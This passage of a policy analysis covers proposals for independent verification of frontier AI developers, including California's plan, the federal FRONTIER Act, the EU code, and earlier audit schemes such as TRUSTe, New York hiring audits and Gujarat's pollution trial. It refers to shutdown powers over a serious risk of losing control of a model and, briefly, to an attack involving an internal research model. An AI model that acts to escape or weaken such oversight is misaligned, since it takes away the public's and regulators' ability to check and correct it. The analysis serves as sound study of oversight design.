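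Anthropic responded warmly but committed to little. CalMatters quotes Cuéllar as saying the company was encouraged to see the report move the conversation forward on topics such as independent evaluation. He did not say whether Anthropic wanted the law to require IVOs, or whether it wanted the state to choose them. Anthropic and OpenAI had already called for embedded evaluators, which Wiblin cites to argue that the plan is less radical than it sounds. But under their pledges, the companies can choose the evaluator and negotiate the terms, and a mandate could take away both powers.

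Trade groups had already made the main arguments against a mandate when they campaigned against SB 813 and SB 315. The proposal addresses some of these arguments better than others.

- **A patchwork of state rules.** The state would refer to national and international standards, which should reduce conflicts. California would still be setting its own minimum, so the objection survives.
- **No accepted standards.** The state would write them, which removes the vagueness that NetChoice attacked in Illinois. It does not guarantee that they will be good.
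- **Too many fields for one body to master.** The California Chamber of Commerce made this argument against the commission in SB 813. It is much weaker here, because the report deals only with catastrophic risk and leaves out harms such as discrimination and job losses.
- **Not enough auditors.** Even supporters accept this one. Wiblin says that there are not yet enough qualified evaluators to audit every frontier developer in depth.

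The shortage of IVOs is the most serious practical problem. If the law required an IVO at every stage of development and only three existed, the state would have to let developers postpone verification, license weaker applicants, or halt work at companies that had done nothing wrong. The simplest solution would be to apply the requirement first to the few developers with the most capable models.

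### Challenges in court

Wiblin expects companies to challenge such a law on grounds of free speech, due process, and California's reach beyond its borders. Federal pre-emption would be a separate threat, but it would take an act of Congress.

The free speech argument would be that a state cannot force a company to make statements about its own products. xAI is already challenging a different California law, which requires AI companies to disclose information about their training data. At a hearing on 18 November, the day Newsom released the report, federal appeals court judges seemed doubtful about xAI's case and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. Their doubts do not decide the case, and the November plan goes well beyond disclosure. The free speech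 argument is probably strongest against a duty to publish opinions about risk. It should be weaker against a duty to let an IVO inspect records in confidence, because the company would not be saying anything to the public.

The second argument is that California would be regulating research in other states and countries. Wiblin replies that, within limits, its laws can apply to any company that does business there. The US Supreme Court gave this view some support in 2023, when it rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the farms were outside California. But that law regulated sales in California, so a rule covering an unreleased model trained in Texas would be harder to defend on the same basis. Oversight during training depends on such rules. The problem hardly arises for the largest developers based in California.

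Due process, the right to a fair procedure before the state takes something away, matters most for emergency shutdowns, because a wrong order could cost a company a fortune before a judge had reviewed it. Under the safeguards UA.News describes, the state would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. It would have to use the least restrictive measure that worked and withdraw the order once the danger had passed, and the developer could ask a court to suspend it. These safeguards answer much of the due process objection, though a court might still question the quality of the IVO's evidence. The routine part of the scheme raises less concern, because a judge would be involved before a developer had to stop work for failing to prove compliance.

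### From recommendations to bills

Newsom wanted a law before he left office in January. On 23 November he said his administration had drafted legislation and he hoped lawmakers would pass it within 30 days (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). The legislative calendar made this unlikely. Chris Micheli, an expert on the Legislature, told KALW in *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026) that every unfinished bill had died when the old session ended on 30 November. The new Legislature would meet for about two hours on 7 December and then adjourn until 4 January, the day Governor-elect Xavier Becerra takes office.

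By 2 December, four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the report but could not introduce them until the 7th, according to CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026). Senator Jerry McNerney, whose SB 813 had ended up voluntary in August, proposed setting safety standards and making evaluations mandatory. Senator Josh Becker proposed a bill on the pace of AI development. Newsom planned another executive order so that agencies could start preparing for laws he expected to pass within months.

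Becerra called the report "a starting point that I will build on" and promised to put standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown authority into law. Wiblin noticed that Becerra did not mention the cap on automated research. His list also does not specify whether the state would choose the verifiers.

When a law would take effect depends partly on the kind of session that passes it. According to CalMatters, Newsom said a law passed in a special session could take effect immediately. Wiblin says it would take effect about three months after the session ended, unless it passed as an urgency measure, which needs two-thirds of both houses and applies from the day it is signed. Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats but could lose only a few votes. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, the same month as Illinois's audit duty. Even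 an urgency law would have to wait for verifiers, because the agency has until May 2027 to publish the criteria for becoming an IVO.

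## Designs in other states, Congress and the European Union

Congress could override California's November plan before it takes effect. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire a federally licensed IVO. In its original form, it would also stop states from imposing their own audit duties. Virginia and Connecticut have passed much weaker laws on IVOs. The European Union relies on a voluntary code for developers and an official power to inspect models.

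| | Must a developer accept outside checks? | Who authorises the verifier? | What access follows? | What does passing bring? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia's SB 384/HB 797 | No | Nobody | None | Nothing |
| Connecticut's HB 5222 | No | The state's Department of Consumer Protection | Depends on the developer's consent | A seal, and some help in private lawsuits |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" developers | Yes, every year | Nobody | Records, staff and systems "reasonably necessary" for an audit | No legal advantage |
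| FRONTIER Act, "very large" developers | Yes, continuously | The US Department of Commerce | The same, for a much broader assessment | No legal advantage |
| EU Code of Practice | Only if it signs, with two exceptions | Nobody | "Adequate" access | Help in showing that it complies with EU law |

### Virginia's study

Virginia's law orders a study of a framework for IVOs but does not create one, although some descriptions of the law suggest that it does. Senator Angelia Williams Graves introduced the Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 384* (2026) in January to write a framework into the state code. In February, a committee proposed replacing the whole text with an order to study the idea, and the study became law.

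Legilist, an online bill tracker, could easily mislead readers about the companion bill. Its page, *HB 797* (2026), marks the bill as enacted but still shows the summary of the original version, which "creates a framework". Fathom (2026) described the study accurately when Governor Abigail Spanberger signed it in April, but introduced it with the claim that Virginia was the first state to "advance" the IVO framework through legislation.

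The enacted text, the Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026), requires a legislative commission to assess whether a framework is feasible and what it would cost. The commission must consider the risks of AI used in Virginia, existing standards, and whether anyone can measure the level of risk. It must consider licensing only if it recommends a framework. Its report was due by 1 November 2026.

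The question about measurement is the most useful, because an IVO cannot certify that a product meets a safety goal if nobody can tell whether it does. But the study covers personal injury and property damage from all kinds of AI, so it may be of little use for understanding the rare catastrophes that concern frontier developers.

### Connecticut's pilot

Connecticut's HB 5222 is closer to Fathom's voluntary model. Section 47 lets the Department of Consumer Protection approve up to five IVOs for a pilot programme. The legislature had already passed a similar pilot in another bill, SB 5, which HB 5222 replaces with "substantially similar provisions", according to a summary from the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). HB 5222 became Public Act 26-100 in May, according to FastDemocracy (2026). BABL AI, an AI auditing company, gives 1 July 2027 as the start date under SB 5, which HB 5222 may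 well keep.

Connecticut's pilot is voluntary for developers. Those that pass verification get a seal of approval and "evidentiary support" in private lawsuits, according to Fathom, which campaigned for the law. California's SB 813 also lets courts consider an audit, but it accepts any auditor's report that follows an identified standard. Connecticut seems to offer the benefit only for verification by an approved IVO, which gives developers more reason to hire one. Fathom does not explain how much weight a court would have to give the evidence.

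The accounts also differ on what the IVOs would check. Fathom describes standards for reducing risk and preventing harm. The official analysis of SB 5 by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) describes a programme "to ensure compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy". Under that description, an IVO could limit its work in the pilot to checking how chatbots handle personal data, without testing whether a model helps people make weapons.

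An institute at the University of Connecticut will evaluate the pilot and recommend whether to make it permanent. This is sensible because nobody yet knows how many developers would volunteer, or whether an IVO that depends on volunteers would ever give one a failing verdict. The results will be less relevant to frontier AI if only makers of consumer products take part.

### Two federal proposals

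The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. The draft also covered research funding, schools and jobs, and as one bill it might have had to pass through eight House committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte and Trahan therefore split it up. Most of the pieces cleared the House Science Committee in July. The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, which the two representatives introduced on 23 July with four other members from both parties.

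The June draft and the FRONTIER Act would both have the federal government license IVOs, though some secondary accounts say the states would. The June draft gives the job to CAISI, the federal centre that already tests AI models, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary*. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives it to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The accounts may differ because states would help enforce the rules. A state attorney general could sign up to receive IVOs' reports and could sue developers that broke the rules.

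The proposals differ in other ways that matter for verification:

- **Who needs an IVO.** The draft required one for every frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue. The FRONTIER Act requires one only for "very large" developers, which over the previous three years took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.
- **Employees who speak up.** The draft would have protected staff and contractors who reported violations of federal AI law. The FRONTIER Act has no such section.
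- **State laws.** The draft would have overridden any state law aimed at the development of AI models, but only for three years. The FRONTIER Act covers fewer subjects and has no end date.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The lower tier closely resembles Illinois's law. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it follows its own safety framework. The auditor needs no licence. It has a clearer right of access than in Illinois, because the bill lists "personnel" and "systems" as well as documents. Halden, the imaginary developer that refused to let its Illinois auditor test a model, would find that refusal easier to defend under this bill than a refusal to let the auditor interview its biology testers.

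Very large developers would need both this annual audit and an IVO. The IVO judges whether the framework is good enough, which neither Illinois nor the lower tier requires. It reports at least every six months, and the developer and the Under Secretary receive the report at the same time, so the developer cannot soften it first. The developer then has 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems, and the IVO has seven days to give its opinion of the plan.

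The access rules are the strongest in any of these American texts. The developer must give the IVO access to unredacted records, staff and systems on request, and any security restrictions must be "narrowly tailored". The IVO must disclose serious limits on its access in its report. A developer that broke these rules could owe up to $1 million a day. Federal officials could read the complete report and its supporting files.

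If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development or use. The IVO has less power over lesser problems. The bill penalises a developer for failing to respond to recommendations, but does not plainly penalise one that responds by rejecting them. The Under Secretary could fill this gap, because the bill calls for regulations on when corrective action becomes mandatory.

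An IVO must decide whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A very useful model could therefore pass with a higher chance of disaster than a less useful one. Some weighing of benefits against risk is unavoidable, but specialists in biological weapons or computer security have no particular skill in forecasting a model's benefits to medicine or the economy, so they would probably have to rely on the developer's estimates. The decision also involves a political judgement about how much danger the public should accept, which Fathom's Andrew Freedman wanted to leave to elected officials.

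#### Keeping IVOs honest

Developers would still choose their IVO, so Scholl's objection about shopping for leniency applies here too. The bill partly addresses it in three ways. An IVO must show that it is independent of the AI industry, under rules that the Under Secretary has 180 days to write. The Under Secretary can order a new assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings. An IVO must lose its licence if models it verified turn out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it had warned the developer and recommended an adequate fix.

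Repeating assessments is the most promising of these, because it could expose a lenient IVO before anyone is hurt. The independence rule is harder to interpret. Like an earlier draft of SB 813, it could exclude verifiers that depend on developers' fees.

However, licensed IVOs would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed. The only exception is wilful misconduct that leads to death or serious injury, which the victim must prove by "clear and convincing evidence". Verifiers need some protection, but this clause is close to the blanket immunity that Brundage and colleagues advise against, and it would leave loss of the licence as almost the only penalty for careless work. The threat of losing the licence adds little, because a verifier that had missed a catastrophe would probably lose most of its clients anyway.

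The bill deals with the shortage of verifiers better than California's plan does. The duty to hire an IVO begins a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one with room for a client, so developers would not have to stop work if nobody qualified. But the duty might never begin, because the Under Secretary can license an applicant only if every part of its plan is "adequate to ensure" acceptable safety, and no existing testing method can ensure that.

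### Illinois and California under a federal law

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act bars states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. The auditing and verification category expressly includes any duty to give a verifier access. It also covers Illinois's annual audit and California's proposed mandate.

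The bill does not define "new". If the word covers any duty beyond those in federal law, Illinois could not enforce its audit requirement. If it covers only duties that states adopt after the federal act, Illinois could keep its requirement, but California would have to legislate before the federal act to have one. The sponsors seem to intend the broader reading, though a court would not have to adopt it. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) presents the bill as a "uniform national standard" for auditing, among other things, that would prevent a patchwork of state rules.

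On the broader reading, Illinois would lose fairly little, because the federal lower tier would replace its audit with a similar one. The main loss would be audits of developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue but have spent less than $1 billion on AI in three years, since only Illinois would audit them. Conversely, a laboratory that spends heavily and sells little could fall under the federal law but not Illinois's.

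California would lose more. It could probably keep designating IVOs under SB 813, which imposes no duty on developers, but it could not require anyone to hire one. State safety standards and shutdown plans are not obviously among the three areas, so California might still be able to tell developers what safety measures to take, but not send anyone to check whether they had taken them.

Trahan has since proposed to reverse this. On 19 November she published an outline of a revised bill with "floor preemption", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Federal law would set a minimum, and more protective state laws would remain in force. California's mandate would probably qualify as more protective, since the state would set the standard and IVOs would work continuously.

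Whether Illinois could still enforce its audit requirement would depend on the wording of the federal law. Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, writes that states could generally enforce laws "at least as protective" as the federal one. That would help Illinois, whose audit is about as strict as the federal lower tier, though plainly weaker than the federal requirement for very large developers. If state laws had to be stricter than the federal one, Illinois might lose its audit. Comparing laws that are stricter in some respects and looser in others could also lead to years of legal disputes.

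#### One national rule or fifty

The trade group CCIA wants a single standard. Its chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions. The figure also concerns state AI laws in general, so it is poor evidence about an audit that applies to a handful of rich companies. A better argument for a single standard is that several states could make the same developer repeat the same audit, though states could avoid much of this duplication by accepting one another's verifiers.

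At a debate on 1 December, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, opposed broad pre-emption but thought the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he also objected to overriding state laws for three years, the period in the June draft, calling it "a lifetime in AI". By his reasoning, the FRONTIER Act as introduced is worse, because it would block the states until Congress changed the law.

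Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center argued at the same event that Congress should match the strongest state protections. For verification, a federal floor seems better for now, because nobody has yet run a mandatory IVO scheme for frontier AI. If a national rule turned out badly, states would not be free to try another.

### Where the federal bill stands

The Great American AI Act is no longer advancing as a single bill, though Obernolte said in September that its pieces could be recombined for a vote in December. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees the day it was introduced, and lists no further action as of early September.

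The November elections then changed its prospects. Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Her version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build their successors. She had not released the full text by 29 November.

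Any bill that has not passed expires when the current Congress ends in early January, so Trahan would probably have to reintroduce hers. A version that protects stricter state laws should please Democrats in Congress, but it gives industry much less of what it wanted from a federal law. It would also need President Trump's signature, because the new majorities are too small to override a veto.

### The European Union's code

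Under the EU's AI Act, companies that offer general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must evaluate those models and reduce the risks, but they need not use outside evaluators. The act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, adds that requirement for companies that sign it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that signs the safety chapter must have qualified independent evaluators test its model as well as testing it internally, unless one of two exceptions applies:

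1. The model is about as safe as, or safer than, a model that has already been through a full risk assessment.
2. The company looked early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Joining the code is voluntary, but signatories cannot opt out of outside evaluation at will. Signing gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the act. Companies that don't sign must satisfy the Commission by other means.

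Both exceptions leave room for abuse. The company first judges whether its new model resembles an old one, which is partly what an outside evaluator would test. A company might also fail to appoint anyone because it offered terms no careful evaluator would accept, such as a veto over publication. The code does not license evaluators or assign them to companies, so a signatory can also choose the most agreeable qualified evaluator.

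### The Commission's own power

Under the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a model itself, rather than rely on evaluators that companies choose, to resolve doubts about compliance that a company's documents leave open or to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. This power applies even to companies that refused to sign the code, such as Meta. A company that denies access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

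A scientific panel of independent experts helps the Commission decide when to act. TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that the panel was formed on 1 June 2026 with 60 members, at least 80% of them from the EU and closely associated European countries. The panel can issue a "qualified alert" about a model that poses a concrete risk across the EU, which can lead to an investigation. A third of its members can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer.

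The panel advises and raises alarms, but companies that signed the code still pick their own evaluators for routine testing, so TNW overstates the case when it writes that Europe has "settled who verifies". The Commission's power is better suited to investigating after something has gone wrong. Officials could use it to pursue the kind of question that OpenAI kept out of METR's inquiry, such as why the company's safeguards failed. But the act mainly concerns models that companies offer in the EU, so it might not cover an internal research model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

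Nearly 30 countries have also backed a joint statement in favour of independent evaluation. Such a statement can help governments agree on methods, but it does not oblige developers to give evaluators access. To secure that access, most of these countries would need their own laws and a market too valuable for developers to leave.

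## What earlier audit schemes achieved

Illinois's first compulsory audits are not due until 2028, so it is too early to tell whether the new AI laws work. However, three studies of older audit schemes in other fields bear directly on the design of an IVO system. One examined a privacy seal that websites could choose to buy. Another examined a New York City law that requires employers to audit their hiring software but lets them decide whether the law applies to them. The third was an experiment in Gujarat, India, in which factories no longer chose or paid their pollution auditors.

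### Privacy seals for websites

In 1999, the US Federal Trade Commission endorsed private certification of websites as an alternative to comprehensive regulation of online privacy. The best-known certifier, TRUSTe, charged websites up to $7,999 a year to display its seal, typically on the pages where customers registered or paid. TRUSTe relied mainly on sites' own reports and on complaints from users.

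Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested whether TRUSTe's seal helped users identify trustworthy sites. If trustworthy sites held the seal more often than untrustworthy ones, sites with the seal should be safer on average than sites without it. Edelman suspected the reverse, because sites that abused their users had a strong reason to look trustworthy and TRUSTe made this easy. Economists call it adverse selection when a certificate attracts the applicants who deserve it least.

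Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, whose software visited websites automatically, to find out which sites deserved trust. The software gave each sign-up form its own email address and counted the messages that arrived. It also installed sites' downloadable programs on a virtual computer and scanned them for spyware. Edelman then compared the results for about half a million popular sites with TRUSTe's membership list.

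Of the 924 sites with TRUSTe's seal, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the 528,457 sites without it. The gap remained after allowing for a site's popularity and type, and when the comparison included only sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail. One certified site offered "free" gifts in exchange for an email address, and the address then received 485 messages a week.

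TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study, replying that 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. Even if both claims were true, the seal could still mislead people, because TRUSTe's rules did not limit how many emails a site sent or restrict the software it offered. A site could therefore follow TRUSTe's rules and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests, much as an AI developer could pass an audit by following a weak safety framework.

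Edelman's findings also warrant caution because he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which he disclosed. He could see which sites held the seal but not which ones had applied, so the evidence that bad sites sought it out is indirect.

The seal also seems to have become less reliable over time. None of the 28 sites that TRUSTe had certified by January 1998 was untrustworthy, but 3.4% of the 1,554 certified by January 2006 were. This is lower than the 5.4% given earlier, presumably because it includes less popular members. Edelman argues that reputable companies joined first and gave the seal a good reputation, which worse companies could then benefit from by buying the seal. He had to judge the early members by their later behaviour, so the trend is less certain than the main comparison.

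BBBOnLine, a stricter competitor, required a satisfactory record of handling complaints and compliance with about three dozen rules. It did better, with only three of its 287 sites in the sample untrustworthy. However, the difference from uncertified sites was not statistically significant, and in Edelman's table for more complex sites the estimated difference favours the uncertified ones. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 of these seals when it closed the programme to new applicants, apparently because so few sites had joined.

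The lesson that applies most directly to IVOs is that a certifier may be too lenient if it is paid only when it certifies. TRUSTe earned a fee when it certified a site and nothing when it refused, and according to Edelman it revoked only two certifications in ten years. Connecticut's pilot offers developers a seal, so an IVO there could face the same temptation. California's SB 813 gives developers no certificate to display, so they have less to gain from a lenient IVO.

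Adverse selection is less likely among frontier developers, at least at first. TRUSTe's seal was cheap and required little of a site. An AI audit can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and lets outsiders into a company's systems, which should deter a developer with something to hide. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published safety frameworks when they invited evaluators in during 2026. But the same was roughly true of TRUSTe's early members, and a seal that brought in large government contracts would attract less careful companies too.

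If this happened, nobody could detect it the way Edelman did, by comparing hundreds of thousands of sites on a measure of conduct that did not come from the certifier. With five verified developers and seven unverified ones, one bad company would change the verified group's failure rate by 20 percentage points.

### New York's audits of hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain software in hiring or promotion decisions to get an independent audit of it every year, post the results online, and tell applicants about the software. The auditor calculates how often the software favours people of each race and sex compared with the most favoured group, but the law sets no pass mark.

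It also lets employers decide whether they are covered. The rules apply if an employer relies on the software's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to override other conclusions, including human ones. Two employers could use identical software, but only one would need an audit if the other gave the score slightly less weight.

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers a few months after the law took effect. The students searched as a job seeker would, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had posted both.

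It would be wrong to conclude that 95% of the employers had broken the law. Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for a missing audit or notice:

- The employer does not use such software.
- It uses the software but has not heard of the law.
- It has decided that its software falls outside the law.
- It is still looking for an auditor.
- It has had an audit done and is keeping the results to itself.
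- It sends the notice to applicants by email or post.
- It has posted the documents somewhere hard to find.

Some of these are breaches and others are legal, and an outsider cannot tell which are which. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". When they wrote to employers to check their findings, 26 replied, and 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another employer had stopped using the software for jobs in New York. This complied with the law, but applicants elsewhere still faced the same software with no audit.

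The published audits had suspiciously good results. US regulators often treat a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it is below four-fifths of the most favoured group's. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below four-fifths, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below it. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had removed a report with two low results before the students began their search.

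Employers had a clear incentive to hide bad audits, although Wright and colleagues do not say that they did. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, which they estimate comes to at most about $550,000 a year, and a discrimination case based on a published audit could cost much more. Their sample came mostly from employers that recruit Cornell graduates, so it may not represent the rest of the city's job market.

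A New York State Comptroller review of the law's first two years, published in December 2025, suggests that the city was not finding the breaches either. The review called the city's enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how officials handled complaints and checked compliance, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer department had examined 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible problems, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*, a secondary source.

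The Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), reported that officials had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. Applicants most need officials' help in these cases. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* notes that the city has promised to improve enforcement.

Frontier AI laws will probably avoid the worst of these problems. Illinois uses computing power and revenue to decide which developers its law covers, and large developers must file a disclosure statement with the state, so officials should know which companies need an audit. With about a dozen companies to watch, they would soon notice a missing report. Illinois also makes the company that built the model responsible for the audit, whereas New York makes employers responsible. Those employers mostly rent their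 software, and their auditors usually cannot see the vendor's training data or how its system works.

But null compliance could reappear inside the audit reports. Halden, the imaginary Illinois developer, might publish an audit that mentions no near misses with biological weapons. A reader could not tell whether there were none, whether Halden had refused to show its auditor the log, or whether Halden had redacted the passage. Illinois tries to limit this by making the auditor describe what it reviewed, which helps only if the description is specific.

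New York's experience with enforcement is more discouraging. Its officials only had to check whether a company used a certain kind of software and had posted a required document, yet the Comptroller found many possible breaches that they had missed. California's proposed regulator would have the harder task of judging whether an IVO had tested a model thoroughly enough for dangerous abilities. Frontier evaluators also still disagree about what their tests measure, whereas New York's auditors have an agreed fraction to calculate.

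### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should choose and pay the auditor comes from a randomised trial in Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required factories with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the factory and the state's pollution regulator.

On paper, the scheme had more safeguards than most of the AI laws. Auditors needed a certificate from the regulator, which they had to renew every two years and could lose for inaccurate reports. No audit firm could work for the same factory for more than three years in a row. Even so, factories paid about $480 on average for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost around $800, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

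Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the system for about half of 473 plants, which they picked at random. For two years, those plants had audits on new terms:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
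3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the repeated ones earned more.

The other plants carried on as before. Near the end of the trial, the researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at a sample of those plants, without warning their auditors, to check how honest ordinary audits were.

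The auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For fine particles from boilers, they reported 93% of plants as compliant, but when the readings were repeated, 59% were over the limit. The auditors' figures clustered just below the limit, where they would show compliance without being suspiciously low.

False reports of compliance fell by about 80% under the new terms. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the fall was not simply due to better auditors moving to the new scheme.

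About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants audited under the new terms than at the others. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The estimate also depends partly on a few extreme readings. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1%, it fell by almost half but stayed statistically significant.

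The regulator's penalties probably explain why the dirtiest plants improved most. It rarely threatened to close a plant that was slightly over the limit. When a reading was more than ten times the limit, it issued a closure warning or had the plant's power cut off in over 70% of cases, so those plants had much more to fear from an honest audit. In Illinois, an equally honest audit might expose Halden to a $1 million penalty, which it could afford.

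#### Why the trial cannot single out one reform

Every plant in the new scheme got random assignment of auditors, central payment and repeated readings together, so the trial cannot separate their effects. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part on its own, and they also expected the parts to depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would win business whoever paid the fee. Without repeated readings, an auditor could take the higher fee and invent the numbers.

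The evidence about the bonus for accuracy is weaker. Reported pollution under the new scheme jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. But this compares one year with another, and something else could have changed at the same time.

The reforms also made no clear difference to whether plants took part. About 30% submitted no audit in the first year, even though the regulator could shut them down for it. Some had closed or disputed that the rule covered them, but Duflo and colleagues suspect that especially dirty plants were staying away.

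#### How far the result applies to AI

The Gujarat trial supports the main objection to letting developers pick their verifiers. It also shows that the threat of losing a government certificate is not enough to keep auditors honest, because many in Gujarat falsified readings despite it. The system lacked regular checks on their work. The FRONTIER Act's power to order a repeat of an IVO's assessment could provide those checks, if officials used it at random and not only after a scandal.

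Repeating a test is in one way easier with AI, because a developer can preserve the exact version of a model that an evaluator tested, whereas a factory's emissions change from day to day. But if two skilled teams get different results from the same model, the lower score doesn't prove that anyone cheated. One team may have been better at drawing out the model's abilities. Gujarat's colleges used the same equipment and procedures as the auditors, but frontier evaluators have no equivalent shared methods.

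Copying the bonus would be risky for the same reason. An evaluator paid more for matching someone else's result would have a reason to run standard tests and avoid unusual ones that might uncover a new danger.

Random assignment would suit frontier AI evaluators less well than it suited the auditors in Gujarat. The Gujarat scheme had more willing auditors than it needed, and they all did much the same job, whereas frontier evaluators are few and specialised. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when an auditor needs a lot of time to learn about its client, as METR would at Anthropic. They also note that reputation may do more to keep auditors honest in a concentrated market, but that recent American history shows it is unreliable without oversight.

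### Paying evaluators from a common pool

Several people have proposed that AI evaluators be paid centrally, much as auditors were in Gujarat. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank in Washington, wants companies and governments to put money into a pool that pays evaluators, so that AI companies no longer pay them directly. She wants to avoid repeating the mistakes made with credit rating agencies. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic has endorsed the idea of a pool.

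*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposed that leading developers each pay about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a fund. Each contribution would have been roughly $10 million to $50 million at the time. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The fund would choose and pay the evaluators, and rotate them after a set period.

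The funding looks sufficient, because even $10 million from one company would pay for a year of the second-deepest kind of audit that Brundage and colleagues describe.

The evaluators' independence depends mostly on who assigns them. The Gujarat trial does not show that pooled payment works by itself, and if a pool paid whichever evaluator a developer picked, the developer could still pick a lenient one. Koivula and Tlaie avoid this by having the fund choose the evaluator. The state could also assign evaluators, as California is considering.

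Control of the fund matters too. The pool in Gujarat held money the researchers had raised, so the trial did not test a pool funded by the audited companies. If a few developers supplied most of the money and could threaten to stop, evaluators might worry about offending the whole industry instead of one client. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, should start the fund. That would probably get it going quickly but would also give developers a say in the early rules. A compulsory levy would be safer, because no company could withdraw its share after a bad report.

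A pool would not stop evaluators from worrying about access either. METR felt that pressure in the Hugging Face investigation even though it took no fee. Gujarat's plants could not turn away the auditor that the researchers had assigned. Evaluators would need a similar right to enter, because a developer with no control over their pay could still block their work by refusing access.

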